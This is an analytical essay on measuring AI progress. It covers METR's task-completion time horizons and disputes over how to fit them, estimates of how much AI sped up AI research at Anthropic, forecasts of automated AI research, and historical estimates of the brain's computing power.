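Suppose an agent completes 80% of its attempts at 12-minute tasks and 20% of its attempts at five-hour tasks. The odds of success are 4 to 1 on the shorter tasks and 1 to 4 on the longer ones, so the 50% point lies halfway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale, at the square root of 12 × 300, or 60 minutes. The slope β is ln 16/ln 25, or 0.86. The curve predicts 64% success on half-hour tasks, 36% on two-hour tasks and 14% on eight-hour tasks.

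Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic axis against its release date. If the agent in the example came out in January and horizons doubled every seven months, the best models would reach two hours in August and four hours the following March.

### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed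 results on the rest.

A long task in METR's sense is like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another fault and only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can make sense of it. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately.

A success rate of 50% is too low for much practical work. The 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, though it doubled at almost the same pace in the 2025 study. People often failed too, completing only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. Kwa and his colleagues had encouraged them to give up on tasks they seemed unlikely to finish in a reasonable time, so their success rate is not comparable to a model's. But it does show that the human baseline is also a statistical estimate and depends on whom METR hires.

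### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025 (207 days, with an uncertainty range of 166 to 240). An exponential curve fitted the data very well, while a straight line and a hyperbola fitted poorly. But OpenAI's o3, the latest model in the study, was further above the exponential trend than chance would easily explain. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggested that the doubling time in 2024 may have been four months.

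The pace has since quickened. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks whose answers a computer can check. The table gives some intermediate points. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR researcher David Rein.

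| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 29 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Best public models | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

A quantity that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold, so no single exponential describes both periods. At the seven-month pace, o3's 110 minutes would have grown to about 12 hours by November 2026. Growing from 110 minutes to 27 hours took 3.9 doublings in at most nineteen months, or less than five months per doubling. That is slower than METR's 3.6 months, but the 27-hour figure comes from different, harder tasks, so the two figures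 are not exactly comparable.

The change does not show that the horizon is on course to become infinite at some date. If it were growing along a simple hyperbola, each doubling would take half of the time left before it became infinite. With a doubling time of seven months or less in March 2025, that would have happened by May 2026, and that date has passed. The figures are consistent with a gentler acceleration, in which each doubling takes slightly less time than the last, or with two exponentials, a slow one until about 2024 and a fast one afterwards.

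New training methods could explain a break around 2024. In September of that year, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers also began using reinforcement learning to train models to take many steps towards a goal, rewarding them when the final result was right. Kwa and his colleagues thought such training was more likely to speed up the trend than slow it, but they also considered that it might be a one-time gain. In that case, growth will slow again once developers have made the easy improvements.

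The speed-up has a large effect on forecasts. The 2025 study extrapolated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. From 27 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours around September 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months. Even doubling every seven months would take it there in mid-2028, at the early end of the study's range.

Long horizons are also the hardest to measure. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks of about that length, some of which the model fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours with this collection were unreliable. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its 50% point lies beyond them, and METR has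 to estimate the horizon by extending the fitted curve past the data. The new tasks in the November update take people far longer, which should help, but timing each one is expensive.

### The S-curve with its inflection in June 2025

Kwa and his colleagues did not fit an S-curve, because the early part of one looks like an exponential and they saw no sign of levelling off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted one to the horizons of the 15 leading models up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

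The result depends heavily on how they measured error. They chose the curve that minimised the squared difference between predicted and actual horizons, measured in time, whereas METR minimises the squared difference between the logarithms of the horizons. A curve that gives GPT-4 a horizon of eight minutes instead of four is wrong by a factor of two, but its error is only four minutes, or 16 when squared. A curve that misses GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% has a squared error of 188, almost twelve times as large. GPT-2's two-second horizon has almost no effect on the fit. The position of the inflection therefore depends mainly on the five models released in 2025.

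Ge and his co-authors calculated a mean squared error of 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. If the unit is minutes, as the size of the horizons implies, the typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, since METR did not choose its curve to minimise that quantity. Their measure also gives more weight to recent models. Using logarithms reverses the weights, so the error for GPT-4 counts about fifty times as much as the one for GPT-5. Neither choice is neutral. Someone who wants to know whether growth has slowed recently has a reason to give recent models more weight, but five points are too few to determine the shape of an S-curve.

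Later results allow a better test. GPT-5, released two months after the June inflection, had a horizon of 137 minutes. A curve that fits the recent models closely must therefore have been below about 137 minutes at the inflection, and its ceiling, which is twice that height, must be below about 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded that ceiling with a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. METR had published this result in December 2025, before the paper came out, but the paper's data stop at a model released a few days before Opus 4.5. The 27-hour figure for November 2026 is about six times the ceiling.

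Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a forecast, and they describe continued exponential growth as plausible. Their own S-curve proved just as fragile because, as METR explains on its page, small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings.

The second model treats an AI system's capability as the product of two parts, the base model and its reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. Fitting it to the same tasks gives an inflection point of November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. METR's November 2026 figures show no slowdown since June, but five months is too short to rule one out.

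They also proved a general result about products of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Each factor grows exponentially long before its inflection point, adding its own rate to the total, and contributes almost no growth long after it. With three equal factors, growth starts at three times the rate of a single factor, drops to twice that rate, then to the single rate, and finally stops. Unlike growth in Kurzweil's chain of S-curves, the product's growth can only slow down unless somebody adds a new factor. The shorter doubling time since 2024 therefore points to a new factor, and training for reasoning is the obvious candidate. On this view, exponential growth will last only as long as researchers keep finding new factors.

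### Longer tasks that are hardly harder

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced ln t in the formula with a flexible curve that could rise steeply in some places and stay level in others, and fitted its shape to the data. They used the same curve for all the AIs, so it converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI in general. Their version was better than METR's at predicting results that had been left out of the fit.

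The curve is close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly more difficult for an AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons in that range are also hard to measure precisely, because a slightly higher success rate moves the 50% point a long way. GPT-4's horizon of four minutes and another model's of fifteen may reflect almost the same ability.

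Progress sped up after the best models left the easy stretch, though one might have expected it to slow. The horizon grew about sevenfold in the 19 months from GPT-4 to the new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then tenfold in the 13 months from then to Claude Opus 4.5. If difficulty is the better measure of progress, progress has accelerated more since 2024 than METR's chart suggests.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Neither their method nor METR's uses release dates to estimate horizons, so the straight line on the chart comes from the data and was not built into the calculation. Their criticism is that doublings of the horizon are not equal steps in ability.

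If an AI could complete every task that human experts can, whatever its length, more than half the time, its 50% horizon would be infinite, because its success rate would not fall to 50% at any length. Kwa and colleagues point out that the trend would have to become faster than exponential before such an AI appeared. The horizon would reach infinity on a particular date, as von Foerster's population curve did, but this would mean only that AI had caught up with human experts at these tasks.

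### Research tasks inside OpenAI

METR's tasks are tidier than most work because they have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and require no knowledge of a larger project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers tasks that the company's own researchers give to AI agents. It estimates that in October the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied greatly with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 79% success rate for monitoring training runs, but agents failed on 75% of tasks that involved writing code for inference (running a finished model). Some researchers nevertheless used up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

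In September, OpenAI had announced in an earlier report with the same main title an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both statements can be true, because an agent can complete some tasks that take days while failing on half of those that take an afternoon. But the completion rates put the agents' 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work at roughly two to four hours, about a tenth of the 27 hours METR measured.

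The technology writer Ramez Naam finds a much larger gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares 80% horizons from OpenAI's and Google's internal data with those extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. For the same models, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies that, at 80% reliability, the companies' agents could complete tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

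Part of the ratio of 133 comes from the extrapolation. METR's 27 hours is a 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, it is between 4.5 and 7 hours, or about 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. That gap is still large, but it is close to Naam's ratio for matching models. The ratio of 133 is a test of a chain of estimates more than of METR's measurements.

Naam answers objections to his comparison. One is that the Epoch index may not be the best starting point, but this matters less if METR's own measurements give a similar ratio. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he studied. He replies, in effect, that outsiders cannot tell because Anthropic has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR did study how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but the public version of that study leaves out the strongest evidence.

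The third objection is that some real assignments are impossible. Somebody has completed almost every METR task, but a researcher may ask an agent to get an unworkable idea to work. This affects the 80% horizon far more than the 50% one. Take the agent from the worked example, with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, and suppose that 15% of its assignments are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all assignments, it must succeed on 94% of the possible ones, so its 80% horizon falls from 12 minutes to 2.4. Its 50% horizon falls only from 60 minutes to about 40. If more than a fifth of assignments were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. The tenfold gap at 50% is therefore the safer estimate.

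Much of that gap may come from how each organisation counts human time. METR times people who are new to a project. When Kwa and his colleagues gave outside contractors software fixes that METR's own staff had already made, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, a three-hour task at OpenAI could count as 15 to 54 hours on METR's scale, and the two horizons would roughly agree. The comparison with contractors rests on only four fixes, though. The models also failed all 30 attempts at writing comments in ten files, which took a staff member less than five minutes, so they differed from staff in more than speed.

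Real work is also messier than the test tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as unclear criteria for success or irreversible mistakes. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. However, on tasks that take people less than an hour, the success rate rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and tidier halves.

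This distinction between level and growth matters for the singularity thesis. If real horizons are a tenth of METR's but grow equally fast, they lag by 3.3 doublings, or one year at the recent pace and two years at the old one. A slower growth rate would matter much more, because the gap would keep widening.

Naam claims that it is widening. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations required. But from March to October, the completion rate on tasks of the same length rose from 23% to 46%. On a success curve as steep as the one in the worked example, that means the 50% horizon grew 3.4-fold, doubling every four months, almost as fast as on METR's tests. Both findings can be true if agents improved mainly on tasks they used to fail and became little more reliable on the easy ones. But researchers also change which tasks they give agents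 as the agents improve, and a few months of data from one company are not enough to establish the growth rate.

### Tasks that need judgement

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it often can in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields, and warned that other abilities might not have sped up as much. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, a test called WeirdML V2, though it had only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models. METR looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends, though the time horizons differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several powers of ten.

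For its November update, METR added tasks that require judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the same update, models usually matched or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation.

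Researchers need this kind of judgement to decide which experiments are worth running. As long as AI systems lack it, human judgement will remain a bottleneck, and AI research will still need people even if the systems' time horizon on checkable tasks reaches several weeks.

The models are getting better at these tasks too. METR rated the test designs that models produced a year earlier as clearly below the standard it wanted, and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline above it. However, a change in grade doesn't give a doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

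## How far AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic

Longer time horizons show that AI can do more of the work of research, but Good's argument also requires that this work make better AI arrive sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

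The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks from 12 August. They reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered models Anthropic had not released. METR dated each one by the day most employees could use it, but did not ask to try these models itself, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

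### The capability index

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from all the results together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Like a time horizon, it has no upper limit. In Epoch's formula, a model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the logistic function, which METR also uses for time horizons.

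Each extra point of C multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, e^α, so a linear rise in the index is already a form of exponential progress. dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that it corresponds to an exponentially growing time horizon. If the index starts rising twice as fast, the horizon's doubling time should therefore halve.

### About twice as fast, with a wide margin

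METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay reads the recent trend as about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as writing that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two.

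The interval covers only the error in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, which would be a reason to distrust the 1.4.

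METR's overall estimate of about two also draws on evidence other than the index. Most of the team agreed with it, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's own figures were similar. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

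Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included important intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the matter, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

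### What caused the speed-up

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has since said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

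The 80% is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic removed the reasons for it. METR thinks other factors mattered a lot when the pace first rose in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause later. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI was not yet making major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff described "signs of life".

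*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's scores on the public Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores accelerated by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. If AI assistance caused Anthropic's acceleration, it is odd that each company's pace has doubled only once. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. In that case, the doubling would be a one-time gain to which AI doing research contributed little.

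Pretraining loss gives a partial test of this idea. It measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so a speed-up from reinforcement learning alone would leave its trend unchanged. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes Anthropic's loss curve. According to 机器之心, an unreleased November model has a much lower loss than earlier models. Reinforcement learning cannot explain the lower loss, although a larger training run could.

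The index chart also leaves room for doubt, because its scores could have reached the same height through one large jump followed by growth at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that a jump at Claude Mythos Preview explains the data from public models fairly well, but argues that the unreleased models rule out a jump with no change in slope. When dprkay redrew the chart with both a jump and a change of slope, the new slope was 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one, which is still a clear acceleration but a smaller one than METR's.

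### Cotra's calculation

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have raised the output of Anthropic's researchers much more than twofold. Ajeya Cotra estimates an increase of about tenfold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

The calculation starts from effective compute, E = MC, where C is training compute and M is the "compute multiplier" from better algorithms. If M is 10, a training run achieves what would once have taken ten times as much computing. The growth rate of E is the sum of the growth rates of M and C, so if E is to grow twice as fast while C grows as before, M must supply all the extra growth. M must then grow three times as fast as before if it used to contribute half of E's growth, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to contribute two-thirds.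 Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and about AI's share of it.

Researchers find these multipliers by testing ideas, which takes both labour, L, and computing power for experiments, K. Cotra assumes that the rate of discovery is proportional to L^0.5 × K^0.5, a Cobb-Douglas function that gives the two equal weight. If K grows no faster than before, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold increase in the rate takes four to nine times the labour.

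Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic hires people at roughly its old rate, so AI has to provide ever more labour to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months at that pace, the required labour is about ten times the unassisted level. The geometric mean of the earlier range of four to nine is six, so the added difficulty contributes a factor of about 1.7. This is the least certain step, because it depends on how quickly ideas run out and on when the acceleration began. If ideas have not become harder to find, the required labour stays between four and nine times the unassisted level.

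The table shows how much the result depends on the other assumptions. Its figures leave out the increasing difficulty of finding ideas and are based on M and C having contributed equally in the past. The last three columns give the labour needed for different exponents on L, where the exponents on L and K sum to 1.

| Overall pace | Growth of M | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
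| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.3 times | 3.2 times | 7.1 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 3.5 times | 5.8 times | 19 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 4.8 times | 9 times | 39 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 10 times | 25 times | 214 times |

With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers and equal exponents, researchers would need only about three times the labour. If experiments matter much more than labour, the labour needed for a doubling becomes implausibly large, which would suggest that something besides AI labour caused part of the speed-up.

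A Cobb-Douglas function also assumes that enough labour can always make up for a lack of computing power. It sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1, while Whitfill and Wu's two estimates were 2.58 and roughly zero. If σ were 0.5 and the inputs started out equally important, no amount of labour could raise the rate of discovery 2.5-fold or threefold without more computing power for experiments.

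Anthropic may also have had more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to buy them more computing power. In his model, progress is proportional to L^0.55 × K^0.45, where L is labour and K is computing power. If AI triples labour and the company also triples computing power, progress triples, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. After this correction, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. In Cotra's version, tripling progress takes nine times as much labour, but would take only 4.5 times as much if the company used twice the usual amount of compute for experiments.

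Staff reports come close to Cotra's answer. In informal polls on Slack in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Code counts give a lower figure, with Anthropic's contributors merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), the first author of METR's original time-horizon study, calculated that the eightfold increase still implies that overall productivity more than doubled, provided the code is as good and as concise as before, but others at METR disagree.

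A tenfold gain in Cotra's sense would require each researcher to do everything, including reading, thinking and holding meetings, ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would not achieve it, because they would duplicate work and wait for one another. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used the same definition earlier in the year and considered it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even a fourfold gain. If both estimates were right at the time, the gain more than doubled within months.

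### Davidson's three links

Cotra expects faster research to produce better AI, which will speed up research again. She writes that simply extrapolating this process leads to superintelligence within a year. Tom Davidson is more cautious. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that people tend to merge: that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, and that progress will keep accelerating once it does, even if computing power stays fixed. He now considers the first much more likely than he did before, and the second moderately more likely.

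The second conclusion depends on a loop in which greater capability provides more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort raises capability. Suppose that 1% more capability, measured as effective compute, brings a% more labour, that 1% more labour brings b% more effort, and that 1% more cumulative effort brings c% more capability, where c is the r of the earlier model. Growth accelerates if the product abc is above 1. If a is 2, b is 0.5 and c is 1.2, the product is 1.2 and growth accelerates. If a shortage of computing power lowers b to 0.4, the product falls to 0.96 and growth slows.

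Davidson changed his mind most about how much labour a given gain in capability adds. If METR is right, labour rose a great deal while the capability index rose by about two years' worth of ordinary progress. He had expected that much extra labour to require a much larger rise in the index.

Davidson's view of how labour affects total effort changed only slightly. Some economists hold that extra labour achieves almost nothing unless computing power also grows faster, and a doubling of progress is evidence against this view. In the first version of his post, Davidson wrote that it ruled out strong views of this kind, but six days later he had weakened the claim to say that it counted against only the most extreme ones. He finds it more plausible that a shortage of computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace, which the assessment does not test. Some algorithms may also work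 only in very large models, so researchers could not discover or use them without larger training runs.

He now thinks the link from research effort to capability is a little stronger. METR thinks non-AI factors contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, so each unit of research may have achieved more than he had assumed. Anyone who doubts that AI contributed much needs another explanation for the extra progress. They should think the link is stronger still, unless hiring or experiment compute grew faster, as Tadepalli suspects.

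Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way". METR's single figure for how much faster capability rose can't support a much firmer conclusion, because many combinations of a, b and c would produce the same figure.

### The AI Futures Project and *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, drew a stronger conclusion. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone (80 per cent of a doubling, on a logarithmic scale, is 1.74). They find that this puts actual progress five months ahead of the scenario. This implies that the scenario reaches the same speed-up around April 2027.

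They forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all of them thought it would likely arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for one in September.

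The group used several methods, most of them simple extrapolations.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of their own speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
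| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can cause an explosion | during 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent, because several use data from the same company over the same months and each extends a recent trend. Three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of the full model, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4%, so keeping only the runs that match the new figure means relying on a small and unusual group of simulated futures. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. They have several possible explanations for the model's error but have not settled on one.

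Their revision is reasonable if the 1.7 figure is accurate, because their earlier forecast had made the present situation very unlikely. But if the true figure is nearer 1.3, which METR would not find surprising, most of the reason for the revision disappears.

### One doubling of pace

The assessment covers one company for about a year, and its benchmarks are mainly well-specified tasks that a computer or language model can grade. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already get most answers right. Gains on such tasks may not carry over to choosing which experiments to run, where models were much weaker in METR's other tests.

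Even a perfectly measured doubling of the pace would not show that it will double again. If an index rises by 29 points a year instead of 15, the corresponding time horizon grows exponentially at a faster rate, but its doubling time is still constant. An intelligence explosion requires the slope to keep rising, and METR compared only one period with another, which gives a single change of slope. Some estimates hint at a continuing rise, such as the increase from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November that the AI Futures Project used. Similarly, dprkay suspects that the speed-up was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached two only recently. Both hints depend on small differences between uncertain estimates.

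A bottleneck could also stay hidden during the first doubling. Suppose σ is 0.5, labour and experiment compute start out equally important, and compute stays on its old path. If AI multiplies labour by ten, research effort rises 1.8-fold. Multiplying labour by a hundred raises effort only 1.98-fold, and no amount of labour can more than double it. If M and C contribute equally at the start, a 1.8-fold rise in effort makes overall progress 1.4 times as fast, which is METR's figure for all developers. Unlimited labour would raise that only to 1.5. A company in this position would see a real acceleration, and its staff would truthfully report working ten times as fast, even though almost no further speed-up was available. If σ were 1, the next tenfold increase in labour would more than triple research effort again.

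*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is direct evidence against the pessimistic case from people who saw the internal data. But METR was not confident in the finding, and Anthropic removed the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

The next year of scores will be a better test. AECI should rise by about 29 points in that year if the pace has settled at its new level, or by about 58 if the pace doubles again. Seth Lifland (2026) reports in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that the unreleased model in Kaplan's post scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best public Claude model. At 29 points a year, the difference is about twelve weeks of progress. A commenter there calculated that the pace between the two previous Opus models would have produced a score of about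 185 by mid-November, so the new score fits the faster trend but doesn't show further acceleration.

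## Estimates of the brain's computing power and the assumption of fixed human ability

A forecast of when AI will reach human level needs a measure of that level. One such measure is an estimate of how many operations per second the brain performs. On a chart of computing power over time, this estimate is a horizontal line, and the forecast date is the point where the rising curve for computers crosses it.

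### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on the retina, a part of the nervous system that he thought engineers could already imitate. The retina is a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that detects edges and movements in about a million patches of the image, roughly ten times a second. According to Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 10⁶ × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

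Moravec checked this estimate against chess. Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chess chips equivalent to a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody has measured that fraction, so the comparison only weakly supports the estimate.

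The step from retina to brain is also uncertain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that he had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume and got 10¹³. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed such estimates for the funder Open Philanthropy. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he finds that the scaling factor can range from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, connections or energy use. He adds that the retina does more than detect edges and motion, such as anticipating movement and adapting to different lighting.

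Moravec expected computers of this power to cost $1,000 in the 2020s, which was about right. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that a $10,000 chip could do up to 10¹⁴ operations per second. At the recent rate, with performance per dollar doubling every 1.7 years, the same speed would cost $1,000 around 2026.

### Kurzweil's connections and Carlsmith's range

In 2001, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By 2005 he was using 10¹⁶ as the power needed to reproduce what each region of the brain does without copying its neurons. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book, puts a detailed simulation of every neuron and connection at 10¹⁹.

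Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to a method that also counts signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections), and he thinks each carries 0.1 to 1 signals per second, far fewer than Kurzweil assumed, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. If computing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, which he thinks could also cover learning.

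| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Connections × 200 per second | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Reproducing what each region does | 10¹⁶ |
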